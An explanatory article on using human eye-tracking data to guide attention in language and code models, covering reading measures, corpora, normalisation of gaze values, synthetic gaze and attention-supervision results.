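# Using human eye-tracking data to guide attention in language and code models

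## What does an eye-tracker record, and what is attention in a neural network?

Gaze-informed training uses recordings of human eye movements to train or adjust neural networks that process text or source code. An eye-tracker, usually a video camera aimed at the eye, records where people look while they read, and researchers reduce the recording to one number per word, the time readers spent on it. Since the late 2010s they have used these numbers in networks that classify sentences, and more recently in networks that summarise code or grade chatbot answers. Most of the work concerns a component called attention, a set of weights that determines how much each word contributes to the network's result. The shared name makes human and neural attention seem more alike than they are. Because gaze is a behaviour with its own mechanics and attention weights are calculated numbers, researchers who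 combine them have to decide how one should stand in for the other.

### What the eyes do during reading

A reader's eyes move along a line of text in rapid jumps, called saccades, and rest on one spot between jumps. Each rest, called a fixation, typically lasts 100 to 300 milliseconds, and the reader takes in most of the visual information during this time. A saccade lasts about 30 milliseconds, according to *Tracking the Mind During Reading* (Kliegl, Nuthmann and Engbert, 2006).

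*Eye movements when viewing advertisements*, a 2014 review, reports that readers of English fixate about 70 per cent of words and skip the rest, and that 10 to 15 per cent of their eye movements go back to text they have already passed. Most of the skipped words are short grammatical words. *Paradigms and Processes in Reading Comprehension* (Just, Carpenter and Woolley, 1982) discusses data from students who fixated 83 per cent of the content words in scientific passages, but only 39 per cent of function words such as "the" and "of". A scanpath is the ordered sequence of a reader's fixations, including the jumps back.

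Most eye-trackers film the eye and use the pupil's position in the image to estimate gaze direction, producing a stream of screen coordinates. Software then groups the coordinates into fixations and saccades, using thresholds for speed and duration. Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues (2025) warn in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* that changing these thresholds can change both the number of fixations and their length.

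Suppose one reader meets the sentence "The film was dreadful". The eyes land on "film" for 220 milliseconds, skip "was", rest on "dreadful" for 240 and then on a later part of the same word for 130, go back to "film" for 150 and return to "dreadful" for 170. Reading researchers would boil this invented scanpath down to several measures, here in milliseconds:

| Measure | The | film | was | dreadful |
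|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fixation duration | – | 220 | – | 240 |
| Gaze duration | – | 220 | – | 370 |
| Total reading time | 0 | 370 | 0 | 540 |
| Mean fixation duration | – | 185 | – | 180 |

First fixation duration is the length of the first fixation on a word. Gaze duration adds any further fixations the reader makes before leaving the word for the first time. Total reading time is the summed duration of all fixations on the word, including those made when the reader returns to it. Mean fixation duration is that total divided by the number of fixations.

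The measures can disagree, so the choice between them matters in practice. Total reading time is nearly 50% higher for "dreadful" than for "film", but mean fixation duration is slightly higher for "film", because dividing by the number of fixations hides that the reader needed three on "dreadful". Barrett, Bingel and colleagues (2018) used gaze data to help train sentence classifiers in *Sequence classification with human attention*, and chose mean fixation duration after testing it against other measures. A row of the table, with one number per token, is a gaze vector, though a usable one is normally averaged over several readers and needs rescaling first.

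### Why some words take longer

Readers look longer at rare words because recognising them and retrieving their meaning takes longer. Rare words also tend to be long, so a fair test has to keep length constant. Hooge and colleagues describe an experiment in which Keith Rayner and Susan Duffy showed people either "The exhausted steward left the plane" or the same sentence with "student" instead of "steward". Over many such pairs, both first fixation duration and gaze duration were longer on the rarer word. Readers spend less time on predictable words, such as "mouse" after "The cat chases the", because the context has already helped them identify the word.

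Word length affects viewing time for more physical reasons. Only the letters near the centre of vision are sharp, so a long word often needs a second fixation, particularly if the first lands near one end. Kliegl, Olson and Davidson (1982), in *Regression analyses as a tool for studying reading processes*, found that differences in the time people spent on words came mostly from the number of fixations and much less from how long each one lasted. They also report a simulation that scattered fixations semi-randomly over a text, with realistic jump lengths but no comprehension, in which long words still received more time. Averaging more simulated readings strengthened the correlation between word length and time on the word, from 0.47 with two readings to 0.77 with eight. An averaged gaze vector therefore reflects a good deal of word length, which anyone could compute without an eye-tracker.

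*Lexical Processing Strongly Affects Reading Times But Not Skipping During Natural Reading* (Heilbron, van Haren and colleagues, 2023) supports the same conclusion about skipping with a much larger analysis. It examined 1.5 million words of recorded reading and used a language model to measure how predictable each word was. Word length and distance from the previous fixation accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in skipping that the analysis could explain. A word's meaning and context mattered more for gaze durations than for skipping, but properties of the word by itself, such as its frequency and class, were still the largest factor. These properties alone explained between 2 and 8 per cent of the variation in gaze durations, depending on the corpus, while predictability alone explained less than 1 per cent. The analysis left most of the variation in single readings unexplained.

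### The eye-mind assumption

Anyone who uses gaze as a stand-in for thought relies on a theory that the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter published in 1980. They proposed that readers interpret each word as far as they can as soon as they reach it, and that the eye stays on a word for as long as the mind is processing it (the eye-mind assumption). If both claims hold, the time a reader spends looking at a word equals the time spent processing it. In *Real Reading Behavior*, Thibadeau, Just and Carpenter built this theory into a computer model of reading. The model normally moved to the next word only after it had finished processing the current one.

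Just and colleagues' own data gave some support to the assumption that readers process a word while they are looking at it. If processing continued after the eyes moved on, a difficult word should slow the reader down on the next word. They found almost no such spillover. A word's length and frequency explained 0.4 per cent of the variance in gaze duration on the following word, whereas the following word's own length and frequency explained 23.8 per cent.

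Later work challenged the assumption. In the 2006 study, Kliegl and colleagues recorded 222 people reading 144 sentences each and found that how long readers fixated on a word depended on the previous and next words as well as the word itself. Findelsberger, Hutzler and Hawelka (2019), in *Spill the load*, tested German sentences that differed in a single word, such as the common "Besuch" or the much rarer "Visite", both meaning "visit". In two experiments with 60 readers each, people spent longer on the next word when it followed the rarer one. Gaze can also lag behind thought, because readers pick up information about the next word before their eyes reach it.

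Researchers disagree about how far this goes. In *Tracking the Mind During Reading Via Eye Movements*, Rayner, Pollatsek and colleagues questioned whether the 2006 analysis showed that readers process several words at once, and *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1* (2024) describes the matter as an ongoing controversy. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because even in E-Z Reader, the best-known model in which readers identify words strictly one at a time, a hard word can lengthen the fixation after it.

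A reader's eyes can also keep moving across the text when the reader isn't paying attention. Hooge and colleagues recount a study in which four people read a whole novel on screen and reported when their minds had wandered. Readers normally look longer at rare words than at common ones, but while these readers' minds wandered, the difference disappeared in both first fixations and gaze durations. Later research suggests that the effect of word frequency weakens gradually rather than all at once.

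The viewing time a network is given for a word therefore partly reflects the difficulty of neighbouring words. Averaging over more readers will not remove this bias, because it runs in the same direction for everyone. Even if the eye-mind assumption were exactly true, long viewing times would still indicate effort rather than importance. Readers look at "steward" longer than "student", but it is no more important to what happens in the sentence.

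### Attention as a weighted average

A network works on numbers, so software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then assigns each token an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents it. The network's layers transform these vectors and mix in information from the surrounding text. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state.

To decide whether "The film was dreadful" is a negative review, the network has to reduce four hidden states to one vector. It could take their plain average, but attention takes a weighted average instead. A small function with parameters learned in training gives each hidden state an attention score. The network converts these scores into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. It then multiplies each hidden state by its weight and sums the results.

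The usual conversion is the softmax function, which raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

weightᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σₖ exp(scoreₖ)

With invented scores and hidden states of only two numbers each (real ones have hundreds or thousands), the calculation runs as follows:

| Token | Hidden state | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
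| The | (0.1, 0.1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| film | (0.9, 0.2) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.21 |
| was | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.13 |
| dreadful | (0.2, 1.0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.58 |

The weighted sum is (0.33, 0.66), whereas a plain average would have given (0.33, 0.38). If the second number increases with unpleasantness, the weighted sum gives the classifier a much stronger cue.

Barrett and colleagues used a simpler conversion, dividing each score by the sum of the scores, which here gives 0, 0.29, 0.14 and 0.57. The difference is small, but it matters for gaze because a human reader who skips "The" gives it zero weight, which softmax never assigns to any token.

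The network learns to assign attention scores during training, so nobody sets them by hand. Training adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to lower the training loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. Many current systems then add fine-tuning, which takes a network already trained on a large body of general text and continues training it on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. The network keeps most of what it learned earlier.

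### Many heads, one reader

Barrett and colleagues' network produced one list of weights per sentence, which corresponds directly to a gaze vector. The network was an LSTM, which processes a sentence one word at a time, in this case once in each direction. The transformer is now the standard architecture for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*), but its attention weights do not correspond to a gaze vector in this way.

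In a transformer every token gets its own weighted average. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *EyeTrans*, which brings programmers' gaze into a transformer that summarises code, compare the mechanism to a search engine. The network derives three vectors from each token's embedding: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of one token with the keys of all the tokens to get scores, applies softmax, and uses the resulting weights to average the values. For all tokens at once:

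Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, and dₖ is the length of a key vector. For the four-word sentence, the softmax in a single attention head yields a table of 16 weights, with one row for each token that receives information and one column for each token that supplies it. A transformer runs several heads in parallel and stacks many layers of them, so a modest model with 12 layers of 12 heads produces 144 such tables, or 2,304 weights, compared with four reading times from the eye-tracker.

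None of the 2,304 attention weights corresponds naturally to the four eye-tracking values. A researcher can average over heads, pick one layer, or add up the columns to see how much weight each token receives in total, and each choice gives a different list. In the higher layers, a weight on "dreadful" is not simply a weight on that word, because the hidden state at its position already contains information from the rest of the sentence. Many language models also work from left to right, so "film" can draw on "The" but never on "dreadful", whereas human readers glimpse the next word and go back to earlier ones.

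One way around the mismatch is to use pairs instead of a single list. A scanpath contains pairs because the eye moves from one place to another, and attention in a transformer also relates pairs. Zhang and colleagues use this similarity by adding to the token embeddings a component that relates elements programmers looked at in close succession.

### Why join them, and where

Human gaze may still be worth using because labels give a network little information about where to direct attention. A label such as "negative" applies to the whole sentence and doesn't show which words made it negative, so the network needs many examples to learn how to weight them. Barrett and colleagues argue that gaze can provide a hint when data is limited. People produce it simply by reading, without having to mark the important words. The recordings can also come from different texts than the ones the network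 will classify. Barrett and colleagues used recordings of people reading newspaper articles and single sentences, and applied them to tweets, text messages and learners' essays. The argument for using gaze should weaken as training data grows, because a network with enough examples can learn useful weights without it. Zhang and colleagues give a different reason, which depends less on scarce data. They suspect that programmers connect the parts of a program in subtle ways that a transformer does not easily learn.

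Researchers have brought gaze into networks by three routes. Attention supervision makes the gaze vector a target. It adds a penalty to the training loss for any difference between the network's attention and human gaze, and in the version of Barrett and colleagues the total is

L = L_sent + λ L_tok

where L_sent measures errors in classifying sentences, L_tok measures the mismatch with gaze, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the mismatch counts. In the example, total reading time gives "film" 41 per cent of the reader's time and "dreadful" 59 per cent. The penalty would push the weight on "film" up from 0.21 and the weights on "The" and "was" down towards zero, and leave "dreadful" about where it is.

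Gaze reweighting multiplies attention scores, embeddings or hidden states inside the network by quantities derived from gaze. *EyeTrans* is a similar method that uses addition instead.

Gaze-weighted training changes how much each token counts in the training loss or reward, without changing the architecture. A mistake on "dreadful" would then count more than a mistake on "was".

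## How does a recording become one number per token, and what if nobody was recorded?

Attention supervision, gaze reweighting and gaze-weighted training all need a gaze vector, which holds one number per token. An eye-tracker records screen coordinates instead, up to 1,000 pairs per second, for a few people reading a few texts. Converting those coordinates into a gaze vector takes several decisions, some of which change the result considerably. Nearly all the text a network will process has no eye-tracking data.

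### From coordinates to words

Software usually finds fixations by speed or by dispersion. A speed-based program marks a movement as a saccade if the gaze travels faster than a threshold, and treats the rest as fixations. Zhang and colleagues set their threshold at 400 pixels per 100 milliseconds. A dispersion-based program marks a fixation where consecutive gaze samples stay inside a small area for some minimum time.

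The sampling rate limits the precision of both. Zhang and colleagues' tracker took 60 samples a second, or one every 17 milliseconds, so a saccade of 40 to 50 milliseconds covers only two or three samples. The average fixation in their data lasted 114 milliseconds, about seven samples, so misplacing its start by one sample changes its length by 15 per cent. That average is also well below the 200 to 300 milliseconds they give as typical. Programmers may scan code in shorter glances, or the software may have split some single fixations in two.

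The next step assigns each fixation to a word. Software draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around every word on the screen and assigns the fixation to the word whose box contains it. The result is only as accurate as the tracker. Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues (2025), in *OneStop*, describe a large English reading corpus that they recorded with unusual care. They used big letters and triple line spacing, and recalibrated whenever the gaze drifted. The average error was about seven tenths of a letter's width. When two of them checked 1,296 fixations by hand, both marked 3.7 per cent as assigned to the wrong line.

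Recordings of programmers are less accurate. Zhang and colleagues report a tracker error of 2.6 to 5.3 millimetres on the monitor, while a letter in OneStop is about 4.4 millimetres wide. An error of that size hardly matters for a word like "statement", but it can move a fixation off a bracket or an operator, and code has many such single-character tokens. Zhang and colleagues also kept only methods (named blocks of code that perform one job) short enough to fit on the screen, because scrolling moves the text away from its rectangles. *Programmer Visual Attention During Context-Aware Code Summarization* (Wallace, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) avoided this restriction by using iTrace, a set of tools that links gaze to the text in a code editor, whichever file is open.

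Researchers then usually average over readers, and they have to decide how to count skipped words. Suppose ten people read a sentence containing the word "the", and four look at the word for 200 milliseconds while six skip it. The average is 80 milliseconds if skips count as zero and 200 if they are excluded. OneStop's readers skipped 36 per cent of words in ordinary reading, so this choice affects much of the text. Counting skips as zero also makes the gaze vector depend more on word length, since readers mostly skip short words.

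### What has been recorded

Most gaze-informed language networks rely on four older English corpora. In the Dundee corpus ten people read newspaper articles from *The Independent*. GECO has 14 native speakers reading a whole Agatha Christie novel, plus 19 Dutch–English bilinguals who read half of it in each language. In Provo, 84 people read 55 short passages. ZuCo recorded 12 people reading about 1,000 separate sentences, some from film reviews and some from Wikipedia, while electrodes measured their brain activity. Its successor, ZuCo 2.0, has 18 readers. OneStop is far larger than any of them, as Berzak and colleagues' comparison shows:

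| Corpus | Native readers | Material | Words in the texts | Word readings recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee | 10 | Newspaper articles | 51,502 | 307,214 |
| GECO | 14 | One novel | 56,410 | 774,015 |
| Provo | 84 | Short passages | 2,689 | 225,624 |
| ZuCo 2.0 | 18 | Single sentences | 15,138 | 272,484 |
| OneStop | 360 | 30 *Guardian* articles | 19,428 | 2,632,159 |

The word count for OneStop covers the original articles. Each article also has a simplified version, and the recordings include both.

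The older corpora have either many words or many readers, but not both. A gaze vector from Dundee averages at most ten people, so one slow or distracted reader can shift it noticeably. Provo has steadier averages but fewer than 3,000 words of text, which is very little for training a network. OneStop has reasonably many of both, and 30 people read each version of each paragraph under each set of instructions.

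The instructions given to readers affect how they read. Half of OneStop's readers saw the comprehension question before the paragraph, and they spent 23 minutes on the articles, compared with 29 for the others. A gaze vector therefore also reflects the readers' goal, which may differ from the model's task. For example, a model may be trained to classify the sentiment of newspaper articles, but few people read them for that purpose.

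Corpora of non-native readers have grown too. A companion to OneStop adds 278 such readers, for a combined total of 638 readers and over 3.7 million word readings, according to *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025). The survey *Eye-tracking-while-reading* lists MECO L2 as the largest English corpus by number of participants. *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* (2026) reports that it has 1,106 second-language readers, but they all read the same 12 short texts. GECO is limited in another way, because its published version lacks full scanpaths, according to *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*. It can therefore supply reading times but not the order in which people looked at the words.

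Eye-tracking datasets for code are smaller. The corpus behind *EyeTrans* comes from 27 computer science students (Zhang and colleagues recruited 29 and lost two to a software fault and a protocol error). They read 162 Java methods of 5 to 26 lines and typed a summary of each. Every student saw 24 or 25 methods, so each method had about four readers. On average, a student spent 27 seconds and 95 fixations on a method. Two raters then graded the summaries, because a student who wrote a poor one had probably not understood the code. The strictest filter based on these grades removed about half of the training examples. The original account describes students recorded at 60 Hz and is more reliable than later papers that reuse the corpus, which describe it differently: the EyeLayer paper calls the participants professional developers, and the EyeMulator paper gives the sampling rate as 120 Hz.

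Wallace and colleagues recorded ten Java programmers who each summarised 40 methods, with access to the whole project each method came from. The programmers spent most of their time looking at other methods in the same class (the unit of code that groups related methods). Studies that show people one method at a time, as *EyeTrans* does, cannot record how they read these other methods.

### Putting milliseconds on the scale of attention

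Researchers have to convert reading times from milliseconds into shares before comparing them with attention weights. An obvious option is softmax, which the network uses for its own scores. McGuire and Tomuro (2021), in *Relation Classification with Cognitive Attention Supervision*, ran into a problem with softmax when they used ZuCo's total reading times to supervise BERT, a widely used pre-trained transformer.

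Take four words that a reader looked at for 0, 180, 240 and 310 milliseconds. Softmax depends on the differences between its inputs, and a lead of 70 milliseconds multiplies a word's weight by *e*⁷⁰, a number with 31 digits. The last word gets everything. McGuire and Tomuro's remedy was to divide each value by the largest in the sentence before applying softmax. The inputs are then 0, 0.58, 0.77 and 1, and the results are much gentler:

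| Method | 0 ms | 180 ms | 240 ms | 310 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax of raw milliseconds | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Softmax after dividing by the maximum | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Share of total time | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

These weights are arguably too even, because a word that nobody looked at now receives 13 per cent of the attention. After the division, all inputs lie between 0 and 1, so no word can get more than *e* (about 2.7) times the weight of another. The effect grows with sentence length. McGuire and Tomuro's sentences averaged 26 tokens. If a reader looked at only one token in a sentence of that length, that token would get 10 per cent of the weight and each of the others almost 4 per cent. A network trained towards such a target learns mostly to spread its attention evenly.

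Dividing each word's time by the total is simpler and leaves skipped words at zero. Su and McMillan (2026) use this share for programmers' gaze in *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*. Barrett and colleagues instead rescaled mean fixation durations so that the shortest in a corpus became 0 and the longest 1. They rescaled Dundee and ZuCo separately because people read isolated sentences differently from whole articles. This method preserves differences between sentences that the other methods erase, so a sentence full of hard words keeps higher values than an easy one.

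### Splitting words into pieces

BERT's tokeniser splits "delicacy" into "del", "ica" and "cy", so one reading time has to cover three tokens. McGuire and Tomuro gave each token a third of the time. This preserves the word's total, although readers don't fixate "ica" as a unit.

Dividing a word's gaze time equally among its tokens preserves the total only until the softmax, which McGuire and Tomuro applied after the split. If the 310-millisecond word in the example splits into three pieces of 103 milliseconds, their combined weight is 0.44 instead of 0.35, but the largest single weight moves to the word that the reader looked at for 240 milliseconds. Tokenisers tend to keep common words whole and split rare ones, so this order of operations makes the gaze vector depend partly on word frequency. Normalising whole words before splitting them would avoid this.

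For code, Zhang and colleagues first match each fixation to a token on the screen and then to a node of the syntax tree, the tree of declarations, statements and expressions that a parser builds from the program. Some tokens belong to several nodes. When an equals sign is both an operator and part of a variable declaration, for example, Zhang and colleagues label it as the declaration because that is more informative. Their network takes only node types as input, so `i < 0` becomes "variable < integer" and the network doesn't have to process pieces of words.

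A pre-trained language model reads the program's text, so anyone who wants to give it this gaze data has to map the data from nodes back to text. Each node covers a range of characters, and every token in that range gets the node's gaze value. A name such as `getIdType` may become three tokens, which all get the same value. A tokeniser can also merge a closing bracket and a semicolon from different nodes into one token, and somebody has to decide whether to add or average their values. The choice of normalisation matters more in code than in prose, where the skipped words are mostly short ones that the tokeniser doesn't split. If the unread word in the earlier example were a name split into three tokens, the softmax method would give it 31 per cent of the attention in total, more than the 28 per cent for the word that the reader looked at longest.

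### Gaze for text that nobody has read

Attention supervision needs recordings only during training, but gaze reweighting needs gaze values for every text the network processes, including new input from users. Nobody has been recorded reading that input, so its gaze values have to be synthetic.

When nobody has been recorded reading a text, the simplest substitute is a dictionary of average reading times. McGuire and Tomuro describe averaging all the recorded reading times for a word across a corpus and using that average wherever the word appears. Words missing from the corpus get zero. "Bank" therefore gets the same value in every sentence, however predictable it is there.

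E-Z Reader, a model that Erik Reichle and colleagues introduced in 1998, can simulate eye movements when nobody was recorded. Its simulated reader identifies each word in two stages. The first is a quick check of whether the word looks familiar, which takes less time for frequent and predictable words. When this check ends, the reader starts preparing the next saccade, or jump of the eyes. Attention shifts to the next word only after the second stage, when the reader has finished identifying the current one. Preparing a saccade takes time, so attention often reaches the next word before the eyes do. If that word is easy, the reader cancels the planned saccade and aims for the word after it, skipping the easy one. Trouble fitting a word into the sentence can halt the eyes or send them back.

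SWIFT, its main rival, lets the reader process several words at once. An internal timer triggers saccades, and difficult words slow the timer down. Both models have few adjustable parameters because their makers wanted explanations that an experiment could refute. They need only each word's length, frequency and predictability, so either can produce unlimited simulated gaze data for any text.

Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Natural Language Processing Tasks with Human Gaze-Guided Neural Attention*, used E-Z Reader to make up for the shortage of recordings. They ran it ten times on each sentence of some 300,000 online news articles, producing 10.7 million sentences with simulated fixation times. They trained a "text saliency model" on these sentences. This network turns each word into an embedding, passes the sentence through an LSTM and a small transformer, and outputs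 one value per word, scaled so that the values in a sentence add up to 1. They then continued training on Provo and GECO, which together contain about 75,000 human readings of single sentences. Finally, they fed the model's output into the attention layers of networks that paraphrase or shorten sentences.

Sood and colleagues tested the saliency model on held-out parts of Provo and GECO and on two corpora not used in training: Dundee and a set of recordings of people reading film plots taken from the web. The main result is a correlation of 0.99 with human gaze on Dundee, calculated after averaging gaze within each part of speech. This shows that the model ranks nouns, verbs, articles and so on in nearly the same order as human readers do, but a model that gave every noun the same value could achieve the same correlation.

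The word-by-word results are more modest. Sood and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure the distance between the predicted and human distributions of gaze over a sentence, which is 0 when the two are identical. On the small Provo corpus, simulated data cut the distance from 0.44 to 0.24. On Dundee, the distance was 0.39 with or without simulated data, though the squared error fell a little.

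Training on E-Z Reader alone gave the worst results everywhere. On Dundee, the correlation by part of speech was even negative, at −0.68. This is surprising because researchers designed E-Z Reader to reproduce such differences between easy and hard words. Sood and colleagues conclude only that simulated data alone is not enough. Something may have gone wrong between the simulation and the network, but either way, most of the model's performance came from the human recordings.

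### Generating whole scanpaths

A list of reading times omits the order of fixations, and several newer systems generate complete scanpaths. ScanTextGAN trains two networks against each other, one to generate scanpaths and the other to distinguish them from human ones. ScanDL starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a scanpath, the way image generators produce pictures. *Eyettention II* (Deng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) predicts one fixation at a time, first the word it will land on, then the position within the word, then its duration. Each prediction uses the fixations so far and a few words on either side of the current word, to imitate the limited span of sharp vision. A pre-trained language model, BERT or RoBERTa, supplies the word representations.

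Deng and colleagues tested it on recordings of 69 native English speakers reading newspaper sentences, and they separated three situations: known readers with new sentences, new readers with known sentences, and both new. These are the average errors in predicting how long a single fixation lasts, in milliseconds:

| Predictor | New sentences | New readers | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training average, for every fixation | 66.7 | 66.8 | 67.9 |
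| Word length, frequency and similar features | 66.0 | 66.0 | 67.4 |
| BERT | 66.1 | 65.9 | 68.2 |
| Eyettention II with RoBERTa | 62.8 | 63.2 | 65.1 |

The system is almost as accurate on new readers and new sentences as on familiar ones, but its accuracy is low to begin with. Even the best predictor has an error of about 30 per cent of the average fixation in this corpus, which lasts about 213 milliseconds. That is only 4 to 6 per cent better than guessing the same duration every time. Deng and colleagues gained a further 4 per cent by including the reader's identity as an input, but this works only for readers already in the training data.

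A change of laboratory reduces accuracy far more. When they trained the system on this corpus and tested it on ZuCo, the error in duration was 75 milliseconds, compared with 36 for a version trained on ZuCo. A few hundred recordings from the new setting removed much of the extra error. People who want gaze data for tweets or chatbot answers usually have no such recordings, so the 75-millisecond error is probably the better guide to how synthetic gaze performs in practice.

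Deng and colleagues also compared whole scanpaths, and found that the generated ones resembled a human scanpath more closely than two people's scanpaths resembled each other. For duration, the similarity was 0.77 against 0.67, on a scale where 1 means identical. Beating the human figure doesn't make the system superhuman, because a system that gave every fixation the same average length also beat it, with a score of 0.72. People differ from one another in many ways, so an average tends to be closer to each person than another person is.

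### Predicting where programmers look

E-Z Reader and similar models are designed for readers who move mostly forwards along a line, but programmers jump around in code. Models of programmers' gaze therefore have to learn from recordings of programmers. In 2023 Aakash Bansal and colleagues trained a network that takes the syntax tree of a Java method as input and predicts how long people would spend on each word.

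Su and McMillan's approach, published in July 2026, fine-tunes a small language model for code on three sets of recordings. They read attention weights from the model's last layer and penalise the model when these differ from each word's share of human gaze time. They always tested on a participant whom the model had not seen. The figures below are correlations between predicted and actual shares of gaze time, and the last column shows how well one participant's gaze correlated with that of the others:

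| Recordings | Bansal and colleagues | Su and McMillan | One person against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 programmers summarising Java, whole projects (Wallace and colleagues) | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 10 professionals summarising Java, single methods | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| 21 programmers looking for bugs in C | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Agreement between the model and programmers is thus about as weak as agreement among programmers themselves. Programmers looking for bugs hardly agreed with one another at all.

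Two features of the test weaken the result. Su and McMillan held out people but not code, and because everyone in Wallace and colleagues' study summarised the same 40 methods, the model had already trained on other people's gaze over the methods in the test. The model also receives the words that people fixated and the words next to those, along with the source code. Bansal and colleagues' network receives only the code, so some of the gap between the two models may come from this extra input. More seriously, code that nobody has read has no list of fixated words, so the model would need one from another source before it could produce synthetic gaze.

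In their second experiment, Su and McMillan held out one function at a time and had their model predict the next five tokens a programmer would look at. On these unseen functions, about 22 per cent of the predicted tokens were right, compared with 19 per cent for an earlier model by Bansal and colleagues and about 5 per cent for two small commercial chatbots that had not been trained on gaze data.

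### Does synthetic gaze contain anything new?

Synthetic gaze predicted only from a text cannot, strictly speaking, add information about that text. Eyettention II uses BERT or RoBERTa plus the length of each word, and E-Z Reader uses length, frequency and predictability. A network that receives their output could have computed most of this from the text itself. Anything new must come from the predictor's parameters, which researchers fitted to human recordings. These might help the network give more weight to some of the information it already has.

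Judging by Deng and colleagues' results, those parameters contain very little information about single fixations. Word features and BERT each improved on the constant guess by about 1 per cent, and with new readers and new sentences BERT did slightly worse than the guess. Eyettention II did better mainly because it also uses the earlier fixations in the scanpath. In that test, however, those fixations came from the human reader whose next fixation it had to predict. For a text that nobody has read, the system can use only its own earlier guesses.

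Averaging over readers removes much of the noise, so reading times per word are more predictable than single fixations. But the predictable part looks a lot like what the objection describes. Berzak and colleagues estimated how total reading time in OneStop changes with three properties of a word. Each extra letter adds 12.7 milliseconds, so "dreadful" would get 51 milliseconds more than "film" for length alone. Each bit of surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is according to the language model GPT-2, adds 6.7 milliseconds, and each bit of rarity adds 2 milliseconds. Of the three, length is the one a language model may lack, since it reads tokens and not letters, but length is also the least likely to help it decide whether a review is negative.

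For ordinary prose the objection mostly holds, and synthetic gaze has to outperform a three-term formula before anyone should credit any benefit to human readers. The best evidence against the objection comes from code. Su and McMillan discuss a Java method that calls `compareTo` with an input involving the variable `fco2`. Neural networks tend to attend strongly to the names of called methods, because these connect parts of a program. The programmers barely looked at `compareTo` and looked much more at `fco2`, which fits an earlier finding that people read the inputs of a call more than its name. Word length would have predicted the opposite. Word frequency might have predicted the result correctly, however, since `compareTo` is a standard name in Java and `fco2` is not. This is also a single method that Su and McMillan picked as an illustration.

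## How is a network trained to match its attention to human gaze?

Attention supervision uses gaze only during training, so it avoids most of the problems of synthetic gaze. In 2018, when LSTMs were still a common choice for classifying sentences, Barrett and colleagues published the version that later researchers copied. They let the network calculate its own attention and penalised it during training when that attention didn't match a reader's. *A Cognition Based Attention Model for Sentiment Analysis*, an earlier paper by Long, Lu and colleagues, trained a model to predict reading times and built an attention layer from the predictions, so every new text needs predicted gaze before the network can classify it.

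### Two datasets and a weighted coin

The network is a bidirectional LSTM that uses attention to take a weighted average of its hidden states. Two more layers convert this average into a label such as "negative".

Both parts of its training loss, L_sent + λ L_tok, are squared errors:

L_sent = Σⱼ (yⱼ − ŷⱼ)²

L_tok = Σⱼ Σₜ (aⱼₜ − âⱼₜ)²

Here yⱼ is the network's output for sentence *j* and ŷⱼ is the correct label. For word *t* of that sentence, aⱼₜ is the attention score and âⱼₜ is the readers' mean fixation duration, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Barrett and colleagues describe the attention scores as normalised, but their formula uses the raw scores, before the network divides them by their sum. Using raw scores makes more sense, because normalised weights add up to 1 over a sentence and the rescaled durations don't, so no set of weights could match them. In a sentence of 20 words, for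 example, the weights average 0.05, while the gaze values might average 0.4.

Only the tweets have labels and only the newspaper sentences have gaze data, so no sentence contributes to both parts of the loss. Before each batch (the few sentences a network processes between parameter updates), the program therefore makes a weighted random choice between the task data and the eye-tracking corpus. When the batch comes from the task data, the network learns from its errors on the labels. When it comes from the eye-tracking corpus, the network still predicts a label, but the program ignores it and compares only the attention scores with the fixation durations.

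Both kinds of batch update the same scoring function and the same LSTM beneath it. The function trained on the gaze of people reading *The Independent* therefore also scores the words of a tweet, so nobody has to record people reading tweets. The trained network doesn't need gaze data for new text either, because gaze affects the parameters only through the training loss, and the network calculates its scores from hidden states alone. The method assumes that whatever holds a reader's gaze in a newspaper article also deserves attention in a tweet, which is far from obvious.

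Barrett and colleagues combined all 2,368 sentences of the Dundee corpus with 700 from ZuCo. They tested the network on three tasks: judging sentiment, finding sentences with grammatical errors in learners' essays, and detecting racist or sexist tweets. The sentiment networks trained only on tweets, so testing them on text messages also measured how well the training carried over to another kind of writing. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over ten runs with different random starting values (seeds). F1 combines precision, the share of flagged sentences that were correct to flag, with recall, the share of true cases that the network found.

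| Test set | Training sentences | Learned attention | With gaze | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative text messages | 7,177 | 43.77 | 45.77 | 2.00 |
| Positive text messages | 7,177 | 57.08 | 58.50 | 1.42 |
| Negative tweets | 7,177 | 35.70 | 40.23 | 4.53 |
| Positive tweets | 7,177 | 63.63 | 64.96 | 1.33 |
| Grammatical errors | 28,731 | 83.84 | 84.28 | 0.44 |
| Abusive tweets, smaller set | 5,529 | 68.29 | 69.30 | 1.01 |
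| Abusive tweets, larger set | 11,225 | 74.16 | 75.61 | 1.45 |
| Mean | | 60.92 | 62.67 | 1.75 |

Gaze improved results on all seven test sets, though more than a third of the total gain came from negative tweets, and the other six sets gained 1.3 points on average. The results only weakly support the idea that gaze mainly makes up for scarce training data. The grammar task had by far the most data and gained least, but the task with the fewest training sentences also gained less than average. Recall rose more than precision, which Barrett and colleagues take as a sign that gaze keeps the network from relying on accidental features of its training data.

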